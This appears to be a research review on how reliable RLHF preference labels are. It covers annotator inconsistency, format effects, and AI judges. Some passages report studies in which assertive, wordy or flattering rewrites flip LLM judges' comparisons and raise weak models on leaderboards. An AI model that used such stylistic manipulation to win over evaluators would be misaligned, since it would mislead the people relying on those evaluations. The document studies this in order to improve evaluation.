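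*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings of prompts, not replies. Each of 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. A language model wrote the prompts at 11 levels of harm, and the team deliberately chose many borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same annotator scored them at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

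These counts are too high as estimates of instability, because similar items can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same reply. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. By their coding, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected. The paper's appendix also gives a larger count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). That count probably includes different models' replies to a single prompt, which people were supposed to score differently.

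Better evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases that involved greetings, thanks and the like, but none of the 18 that involved opinions, contested values or creative tasks.

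People clearly sometimes give the same reply very different scores. But the team selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, partly by type of content, so it isn't surprising that greetings ended up as non-attitudes. Some of the repeats may not have been separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together. If they were identical, a participant who felt obliged to pick a winner might have moved the sliders apart.

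For the rewording test, the researchers used the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 observations, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. The pairs behaved differently:

- Two prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For 24% of annotators the scores were more than 30 points apart, and the average was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. One person gave them 100 and 0.
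- Two asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. Here 22% of annotators gave scores that far apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49.
- Two asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Only 5% of annotators gave scores that far apart, and both averages were 6.

Rewording the reactor prompts seems to have changed the average judgment, unless annotators noticed a difference in substance that the researchers missed. Individual scores for the app prompts changed a lot but in no common direction, so a model trained on everyone's scores would learn little from the change in wording. No one in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so it isn't possible to tell how much of this variation would have occurred without rewording. A follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants, two of whom (13%) were inconsistent.

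### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

The strongest claim in Ghafouri and colleagues is that inconsistency biases the overall result. They had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the annotator's scores}}$$

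They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

Prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should give them different scores. One annotator might give 95 to each of the 120 prompts that touch on any harmful theme and 10 to the remaining 30. The average score would be 78, and the ratio of variation within themes to variation across the whole set would be 0, because scores within each theme don't vary. Another annotator might grade every prompt by its severity, with scores that vary as much within each theme as across the whole set. That annotator's ratio would be about 1, and the average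 might be 50.

The first annotator looks consistent and strict only because they used the scale crudely. Dividing by each person's variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't help here. The correlation could therefore arise partly because annotators who score near the ceiling don't distinguish much between moderate and severe harm.

The paper also reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. They don't report how many verdicts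 would change if they kept a random half of the annotators, and the number might not be small because so many prompts are borderline. They also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained could tell plainly harmless prompts from plainly harmful ones. If people were careless, they argue, their answers to the obvious prompts should have suffered too, not just their answers to the reworded ones. The 5% rate on the Goldman Sachs prompts supports them, since carelessness at that rate wouldn't explain 24% on the reactor prompts. But people can pass an attention check and still lose concentration somewhere in 150 prompts, and even attentive people vary more on hard cases than on easy ones. Ghafouri and colleagues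 also argue that the types of inconsistency in PRISM vary with the type of content, but this argument is weak because they used the content to assign the types.

Another objection is that reward models already allow for noise. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be reasonable. The team accepts this for many constructed preferences. But when a wording or layout pushes most annotators the same way, the effect is systematic rather than random, so a model of the labels would need a separate term for it.

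### Why labels alone cannot settle the matter

Adding that term is easy. Let *u* be the value an annotator places on an answer, and let φ be a surface feature such as its length. The weight *w_f* says how much format *f* makes that feature count. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

$$P_f(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)+w_f\,[\varphi(A)-\varphi(B)]\big).$$

A reward model trained on labels from one format learns only the sum *u* + *w_f*φ, up to an arbitrary constant, so no amount of data from that format can show how much of the sum is value.

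Adding a second format can show how much the weight on length differs between formats. In this example, length is measured in hundreds of words, and A is 100 words longer than B. When annotators compare the two, 60% choose A, which means a gap of 0.41. When they score them separately, 45% give A the higher score, which means a gap of −0.20. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes the unknown values and shows that the weight on length is 0.61 higher in the comparison. The second format is still not enough, because several accounts fit these labels equally well.

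| Assumption | Weight when comparing | Weight when scoring | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring adds nothing for length | 0.61 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Comparing adds nothing for length | 0 | −0.61 | 0.41 |
| The formats err equally in opposite directions | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

If scoring is the neutral format, B is better. If comparing is, A is better. Adding more formats doesn't solve the problem, because for any number *k*

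$$\big(u+k\varphi\big)+\big(w_f-k\big)\varphi=u+w_f\varphi.$$

Moving an amount *k* of the weight on length from every format into the annotator's values therefore changes no predicted labels. Real data are even harder to interpret because annotators may also be more careless in one format than in another, which shrinks all the gaps in that format towards zero.

The order of the answers is an exception. Suppose 70% choose A when it appears first and 50% when it appears second, giving gaps of 0.85 and 0. If position helps whichever answer comes first by the same amount, the difference in value is the average of the two gaps and the effect of position is half their difference, both 0.42. We can treat the effect of position as an artifact because nobody thinks appearing first makes an answer better, but people disagree about whether length, confidence or politeness does.

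Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

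Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't settle what they want, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A third is that they want the opposite and get everything wrong. Even if researchers found a sensible account, they could reverse both the wants and the planner, the process that turns wants into actions, to get an account of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite.

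Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Both explanations predict the same call, even though they give her opposite goals.

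Narrowing the choice therefore requires something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they agree that someone has made a mistake. The formula for annotations already includes several, so it leaves only *k* undetermined rather than the whole reward function. Each row of the table adds another assumption.

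### Two difficult cases

An annotator might prefer longer answers however the question is asked, picking them in comparisons, giving them higher scores, and doing the same a month later under different wording. By the definition above, this preference is a stable value and not an artifact.

A consistent preference for longer answers could still be a mistake. The annotator may enjoy detail, or may assume that a longer answer took more care and never check. Repeating the question can't separate these explanations, because the annotator would choose the longer answer each time in either case. Consistency checks find only biases that vary between formats. A more useful test would be to tell the annotator that the extra paragraphs are filler and see whether the preference remains, though someone would still have to decide that the informed judgment is the one that counts.

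Suppose an annotator likes long answers but is instructed to prefer short ones. The annotator follows the instructions carefully and gives the same labels every time, but the labels would reverse if the developer reversed the instructions. These labels are almost entirely artifact if they are used to measure the annotator's taste, though they may be an excellent measure of what the developer wants.

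### What the label is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under extension, they apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, and the developer can overrule them. Under evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

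Real projects differ in the role they assume annotators play. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. Coyne classifies this as extension. A team at Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classifies as evidence. The conclusion about each of the two difficult cases depends on which role is assumed.

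| Role of the annotator | What the label should match | Always prefers longer answers | Follows the developer's rule against personal taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's judgment | Wrong if the developer wants brevity | Right |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | Wrong when the longer answer is less accurate | Right only if the rule tracks accuracy |
| Evidence about preferences | The views of some population | A valid observation | Misleading |
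| Authority | The annotator's own decision | A valid vote | The developer's vote, not the annotator's |

The role also determines which checks make sense. Comparing labels with the developer's own answers is a good check under extension, and agreement among annotators is useful under extension or when the question is factual. Neither check suits labels meant to represent a population's preferences or decisions, since people can legitimately disagree. Repeating a question is useful under all three roles, because a developer can do little with scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting.

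Annotators' judgments may need to play several roles in training one reward model. Coyne recommends treating them as extension on matters of style, as evidence on factual accuracy and on what a community finds offensive, and as authority on political controversies. A developer that collects a single overall preference mixes these roles, especially if the instructions don't tell annotators whose standard to apply.

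Choosing a role can also supply the missing assumption about *k*. Under extension, the developer can state how much length is worth. For factual questions, the developer can check whether longer answers are more accurate. When the aim is to learn what annotators themselves prefer, the developer has no such standard. The best option may then be to show annotators that their answers conflict and ask which one they stand by, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students.

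Filtering annotators raises the same issue. Removing inconsistent annotators makes the labels more accurate if whether a prompt is harmful is a matter of fact and those annotators are poor at detecting it. But if the annotators are meant to represent the public, removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms group would mostly remove the people who judge prompts less harshly, and a high variance ratio is a poor reason to exclude their ratings.

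## Scoring answers one at a time versus comparing them

Lichtenstein and Slovic had students choose between two bets and later price each one. Annotators do something similar when they compare two AI answers in one task and score each answer separately in another. Developers sometimes treat the two formats as interchangeable. They can easily record scores of 5 and 4 as a preference for the answer that scored 5.

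In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether preferences derived from scores match the ones annotators state directly. The small open model Alpaca-7B wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored answers from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better answer in each pair. People did both tasks for 500 of the pairs. The guidelines for both tasks covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

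People's verdicts differed between the two formats on 59.4% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's differed on 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures.) The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3 / 27.7 | 12.4 / 14.7 | 15.1 / 15.0 |
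| Scores: answer 1 higher | 8.2 / 9.7 | 13.1 / 7.4 | 7.8 / 4.5 |
| Scores: answer 2 higher | 9.3 / 9.7 | 6.4 / 4.4 | 14.2 / 6.9 |

### Ties and strict reversals

Only pairs where scoring and comparison produce opposite winners are strict preference reversals. They make up 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by GPT-3.5.

| Relation between the verdicts | People | GPT-3.5 |
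|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Scores tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Scores pick a winner, comparison is equal | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three-quarters of the disagreement among people, and 85% of GPT-3.5's, comes from pairs that tie in only one format. Scores often tie because annotators use so little of the scale. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and most of GPT-3.5's scores were 5 or 6, so converting scores into preferences produced ties in 57.4% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 40.8% of people's. Someone can consistently give two answers a 6 and still prefer one of them, because a seven-point scale can't record small differences.

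A tie in the comparisons means something different for people and for GPT-3.5. People could tick a box marked "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". GPT-3.5 had no such option. Instead, the team showed it each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" if its pick changed, which happened in 47.1% of pairs. Some of these pairs probably had answers of similar quality, but other ties may only reflect a bias toward answers in a certain position. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) used the same rule for AI judges of search results and found tie rates from about 24% to over 45%, with more ties when the passages were closer in relevance.

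When scoring and comparison both produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time when people judged the answers and 38% of the time when GPT-3.5 did. If the results of the two formats were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

### How much is ordinary disagreement?

In the experiments with bets, each student both chose between bets and priced them. Here, 13 people scored answers and another 13 compared them, so some of the reversals must come from differences between people. The fair baseline for the reversals is how often people disagree when they all use the same format.

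Bansal and colleagues report that a fourth person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit given when only one of the two judgments was "equal". Under the same rule, people's scores and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). By this measure, switching formats causes no more disagreement than switching annotators does.

The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first compares one person with a majority, while the second compares two labels that each combine three people's judgments. Combined labels are less noisy and should agree more often, so the format may have an effect that doesn't show in these figures. Both figures are also low, given that unrelated labels with this many ties would agree about 55% of the time under the half-credit rule.

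The scores were noisy too. A fourth person's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. In the pairs that reversed, the two answers' scores were 1.28 points apart, compared with 1.58 in pairs where both formats picked the same winner. Reversals are more common when the answers are close, as one would expect from noise. Even when the same people repeated a comparison in the same format for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

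It would be a mistake to conclude that format doesn't matter, because disagreement rates are a poor way to detect its effects. Leaving ties aside, let *p_c* be the probability that a comparison favours answer A, and *p_s* the probability that scores favour it. If judgments are independent, two judgments in different formats disagree with probability *p_c*(1−*p_s*) + *p_s*(1−*p_c*). Two in the same format disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-format rates from the cross-format rate gives the extra disagreement due to format:

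$$p_c(1-p_s)+p_s(1-p_c)-\big[p_c(1-p_c)+p_s(1-p_s)\big]=(p_c-p_s)^2.$$

Suppose 60% of people favour answer A when they compare answers, but only 40% favour it when they score answers one at a time. The format has reversed the majority, yet two randomly chosen people would disagree 52% of the time if they used different formats, compared with 48% if they used the same one. With 500 pairs, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so a study could easily miss an effect this large.

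It is better to test for shifts in a common direction, because these accumulate over many pairs while random errors cancel out. The table above can't show such shifts because the choice of which answer to call "answer 1" is arbitrary. The team checked whether either format favoured longer answers and found no such tendency in these data.

### Reward models trained on each format

The team's other experiment is more sensitive to systematic differences. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by both scoring and comparing them.

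When people compared answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people scored the answers instead, training on comparisons no longer had an advantage. The score-trained model's picks improved on ordinary answers by 5 points and the comparison-trained model's by 4.3.

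The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. The team repeated the experiment with a smaller network, RoBERTa, as the reward model. To test whether the type of loss explained the result, they also converted the scores into preferences and trained a third reward model on those. The table shows how often the answers each model picked beat DaVinci-003's.

| Training labels | GPT-3.5 scores the answers | GPT-3.5 compares the answers |
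|---|---|---|
| Scores | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Scores converted into preferences | 46% | 45% |
| Comparisons | 42.0% | 47.3% |

Reward models did better on each evaluation when their training labels came from the same format as the evaluation. This held even when all the training data were preferences, so the loss function can't be the main reason.

Noise doesn't explain the crossover well either, because if one format merely gave noisier labels, the reward model trained on them should do worse in both evaluations. The crossover suggests that GPT-3.5 favours somewhat different qualities when it scores answers than when it compares them, and that reward models learn the difference. Each gap in the table is only two or three times the sampling error of a single win rate, but the direction was the same in three separate groups of test instructions. This is the paper's best evidence for a real format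 effect, but it mostly concerns an AI judge. The human results are weaker, since people's scores didn't clearly favour either model.

The experiment implies that a developer who both trains and tests on comparisons will get an inflated result, and could wrongly conclude that comparisons are the better training data.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers or when they score them one at a time. The judges were four open models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or more. In one experiment, they first judged pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, with instructions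 not to change any facts or correct any errors.

Rewriting the losing answer in a new style made it win in about 35% of comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when the judges scored the answers separately. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites flipped comparisons at similar rates (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%). The four judges were also similar, with averages from 32% to 38% for comparisons and from 9% to 10% for separate scores.

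Some of these flips may not have been caused by the three styles. Any rewrite can change the verdict on a close pair, and the experiment had no control group of losing answers that were only paraphrased. The missing control would matter less when comparing the two formats, since the same rewrites were used in both.

Another experiment used answers whose quality a program could check. Each of 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting rules. One prompt asked for a summary of how to pay taxes, in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and three specific keywords. The team took answers that followed every rule and restyled them without breaking any. It told the judges to consider only the formatting rules and to call a tie if both answers were equally good.

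A careful judge should have called a tie every time. When the judges scored the answers one at a time, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and tended to prefer the assertive, wordy or flattering version. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5, which called a tie for only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs, although it had that option. Bansal's human annotators said "equal" for 31% of pairs, although they were told to use that option sparingly.

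Style could therefore decide many comparisons even if it matters little to the judge. Suppose two answers are equal in quality, but one has an assertive tone that adds 0.05 to the value a judge places on it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with that slight preference would split 51 to 49 in its favor. An AI judge that always reports its most probable verdict would choose the assertive answer every time.

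### Are scores more robust or only coarser?

A format can resist manipulation simply because it is insensitive to small changes. Suppose a judge's underlying estimates are 5.3 for one answer and 4.9 for another, and rewriting the weaker answer in a confident tone adds 0.5 to its estimate. In a comparison, the weaker answer now wins by 5.4 to 5.3. If the judge has to give whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite. The tone influences the estimate equally in both formats, but rounding hides the change in the scores.

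The low flip rate for scores and the many ties between equal answers could both come from this. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would do even better on both measures.

Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test that such a judge would fail. They took answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, made them more assertive, and paired them with plain answers that followed every rule. Without the assertive tone, the two larger judges usually recognised the better answer whether they were scoring or comparing, especially when the other answer broke several rules. With the tone, their comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of their scores barely changed. Scoring really was more robust on this task, because the scores still reflected the broken rules and were mostly unaffected by the tone.

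Exploiting the same bias can raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. When the team made the answers of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on scores.

On other tasks too, scores can miss many differences that the same judge detects when it compares answers directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them in pairs. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs had tied scores. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the dataset's quality labels favoured one answer, and GPT-5's comparisons agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 66% when the gap in quality was small and 94% when it was large.

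Those quality labels are stored scores that stand in for true quality. Comparisons also did worse than scores when the judge had to choose the best of four answers by comparing every pair under a budget.

AI judges often bunch their scores at the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that GPT-4 had preferred often received more than 8 out of 10, but two of the judges also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. At least one score in five changed when the same judge scored the same answer again.

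Coarse scores cause only part of the conflict between the two formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges and found that scores on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons for 23% to 37% of pairs, counting a tie in only one format as a conflict. The team then used a 100-point scale and averaged all possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of taking the single most likely score. The conflict rate fell from 23% to 15% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o, so most of the conflict remained.

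Comparisons can also create distinctions that aren't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers out of 10, and the average scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points, neither of which was statistically significant. When the models had to compare the answers, they still chose winners, and often chose different ones when they repeated the comparison. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links both this kind of inconsistency and AI judges' disagreements with people to how close the two answers are.

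An answer might therefore win a close comparison because it is slightly better, because the rater likes its style, or by chance, and repeating the comparison can rule out only chance.

### Why comparing can help and mislead

Hsee's work on evaluability suggests that comparing answers should improve judgment, because it lets people give proper weight to features that are hard to judge alone. Bansal and colleagues' findings seem to support this. According to their abstract, people gave dense answers higher scores when rating them one at a time but cared more about accuracy when comparing them.

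Their most detailed example shows the opposite. The task asked for a question of 15 to 30 words with a blank in it, using the word "peeling" and naming PersonX and PersonY once each. One answer was a short question with no blank. The other was a rambling story about PersonX and PersonY sharing an orange, which repeated their names and gave the answer at the end. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, one of them because the short question was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the answers one at a time gave the short question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules the story broke.

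One example can't establish how people generally behave. But it closely resembles the result with assertive answers, and evaluability can explain both. Comparing two answers makes any difference between them easier to notice, whether or not the difference is important. The effect on accuracy depends on which features the judge could assess without a comparison.

Annotators can easily check formatting rules in a single answer because the prompt states them. They can count the paragraphs, for example, without seeing another answer. Tone is harder to judge alone because the prompt sets no standard for it, and a confident answer may seem normal until it appears next to a hesitant one. When a prompt sets formatting rules, comparing answers adds little information about whether they follow those rules but makes tone much more noticeable.

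Comparing answers can reveal errors and omissions that an annotator who doesn't know the facts might miss when scoring one answer at a time. For example, the annotator may not notice a wrong date in a history answer if they see only that answer. If a second answer gives a different date, they know that at least one is wrong and can look it up. A missing warning is also easier to spot when the other answer includes it.

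This explanation hasn't been tested directly on AI answers. One could adapt Hsee's CD player experiment by showing annotators several typical answers to the same prompt, from poor to excellent, before they score an answer. If annotators miss errors when scoring because they have no reference point, their scores should then move closer to the results of comparisons.

The explanation also fits a small experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had annotators score two answers shown together. Annotators used the same 1–7 scale as when they scored answers separately, but the preferences implied by the two sets of scores differed for 58% of 500 pairs. That would suggest that seeing the answers together matters even when the scale stays the same. But the figure again includes ties, and there is no measure of how much the scores would have varied if annotators had repeated the original task.

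Differences between the judges could also explain some of the tension, since Tripathi and colleagues tested neither people nor judges from the leading companies. The literature review in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that wordiness and tone sway both people and AI judges more when they compare answers, but that answers written to deceive the judge work better when it scores them one at a time.

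### Training on both formats

Nvidia researchers collected both scores and comparisons for the same answers, which makes it possible to see what each contributes to a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which they preferred and by how much. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

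The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. These preferences are compatible with the scores and add detail that a five-point scale can't capture.

Agreement was much higher than Bansal and colleagues found, but the annotators saw both answers while scoring them and stated their preference immediately afterwards. Someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 3 will probably prefer the first, if only to be consistent. The team also removed outlying judgments and averaged the rest. Annotators for *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, likewise scored two answers from 1 to 5 before comparing them. Collecting both kinds of label together is efficient, but it probably hides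 much of the effect of format.

The team trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the comparisons, they tried the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and a version that gives more weight to strong preferences:

$$L=-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which the reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score.

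| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Scores, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7% |
| Scores, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

Extrapolation means taking the parameter change from the score-trained model to the combined one and continuing in the same direction. The team searched for the step size that worked best.

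HelpSteer2-Preference found that scores and comparisons produced equally accurate reward models when each was trained with its best loss. It concluded that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Combining the two gained 0.7 points over scores alone, or 1.1 with extrapolation. This gain depended on knowing how strongly annotators preferred the winner, since adding comparisons that recorded only which answer won didn't improve on the score-trained model.

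These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so a score of 93% has a sampling error of roughly half a point. Several of the same researchers had abandoned the benchmark by the time they published *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor dataset. They noted that the best models scored above 95%, leaving little room to improve, and that some questions gave away the right answer. In the mathematics questions, for instance, the correct solutions laid out the final result differently from the incorrect ones.

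Two reward models could also each be right 93% of the time and still have learned different preferences about tone or density. Those differences would matter most for close pairs. RewardBench can't show them because it records only whether a model picks the designated winner. The crossover in Bansal's experiment came from evaluating the selected answers in both formats, and the Nvidia team didn't repeat that test. Similarly, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, survey researchers Alwin and Krosnick reported in 1985 that ratings and rankings were about equally good at measuring people's overall preferences but captured different aspects of them.

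To isolate the effect of format on people, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to score or compare answers, then later have some repeat the same task and others switch. The repeated judgments would measure ordinary inconsistency, and any additional disagreement among those who switched would come from the format. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides some of the data needed. For 50 open-ended prompts with 15 answers each, 25 people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and annotators also compared pairs of answers to the same prompts, for a total of 31,250 judgments. With 25 scores per answer, researchers can estimate the noise in the scores much better than Bansal and colleagues could with four, and so test whether people's comparisons favour different answers from the ones they score highest.

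## The wording of the question and the instructions to annotators

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording can change people's answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television or whether it should allow them. Someone who answers no to one should answer yes to the other, but the choice of verb affects the results. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, and annotators often give an opinion when they choose the better of two AI answers.

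It is hard to measure how far a new wording moves annotators from their values, because nobody knows those values to begin with. One experiment avoids this problem by teaching people a set of values before asking them any questions.

### A game with a known reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game played on a grid. In the paper's example, a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People learned the rules by driving the vehicle, then saw pairs of short paths and picked one from each pair.

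Even when everyone knows the points, there are at least two ways to judge a path. One is its partial return, the points earned along the way. The other is its regret, which measures how much the moves cost compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here *V\** is the most a player can expect to earn from position *s_t*, and *Q\** is the most the player can expect to earn after making move *a_t* from there.

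Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so that driving straight to it earns 50 − 10 = 40 points. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path B goes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. A has the better partial return, but it is now 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 36 points, while B can still finish with 40. A's regret is 4 and B's is 0, so B shows the better decisions.

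Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare partial returns. If people compare regrets instead, these algorithms will misinterpret their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether changing the question would bring people's choices closer to an algorithm's assumptions. They randomly assigned people to three groups of nine, which judged the same pairs of paths but saw different questions.

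They also ran a version with ten people per group in which some squares were tunnels that sent the vehicle to another tunnel at random. A good decision could then turn out badly, so regret differs from a third measure, the change in expected return, which also depends on where the vehicle ended up. The table compares each question with the neutral one, "Which path do you prefer?"

| Game | Question | Intended measure | Shift in people's choices | Learned reward |
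|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant (p < 0.05) | Better |
| No chance | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Smaller, not significant | Better |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | Not significant, but a significant shift towards regret | Better |
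| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant | Mixed |

To judge the learned reward, the team trained reward functions on many subsets of the choices, worked out the best way to play under each, and scored that play with the true points. "Better" in the table means that the play was near-optimal (more than 90% of the way from random to perfect play) more often. With the tunnels, asking about decision-making helped when there was plenty of data, but made no difference or did harm when there was little. These comparisons of learned rewards are based on reading graphs, not on a statistical test.

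The tunnel game shows that a question can affect answers in ways its designers didn't intend. The team wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle ended up, but it mainly made them judge the quality of the decisions, which shifted their answers towards regret. The question that asked about decisions directly had no significant effect. Without a known reward, the team would have seen that the answers had changed, but not how.

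The evidence for each shift is weak. The significance tests treat hundreds of judgments as independent observations, but they came from only nine people. The team also made several comparisons, so one or two could have reached p < 0.05 by chance.

Other ways of influencing people worked much better. In one experiment with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved strongly towards whichever measure they saw (p < 0.01 for both). In another, teaching ten people per group to calculate one of the measures, and having them practise with feedback, also had a clear effect (p < 0.01 for both). The trained groups also saw a reworded question, so training may not explain the whole effect.

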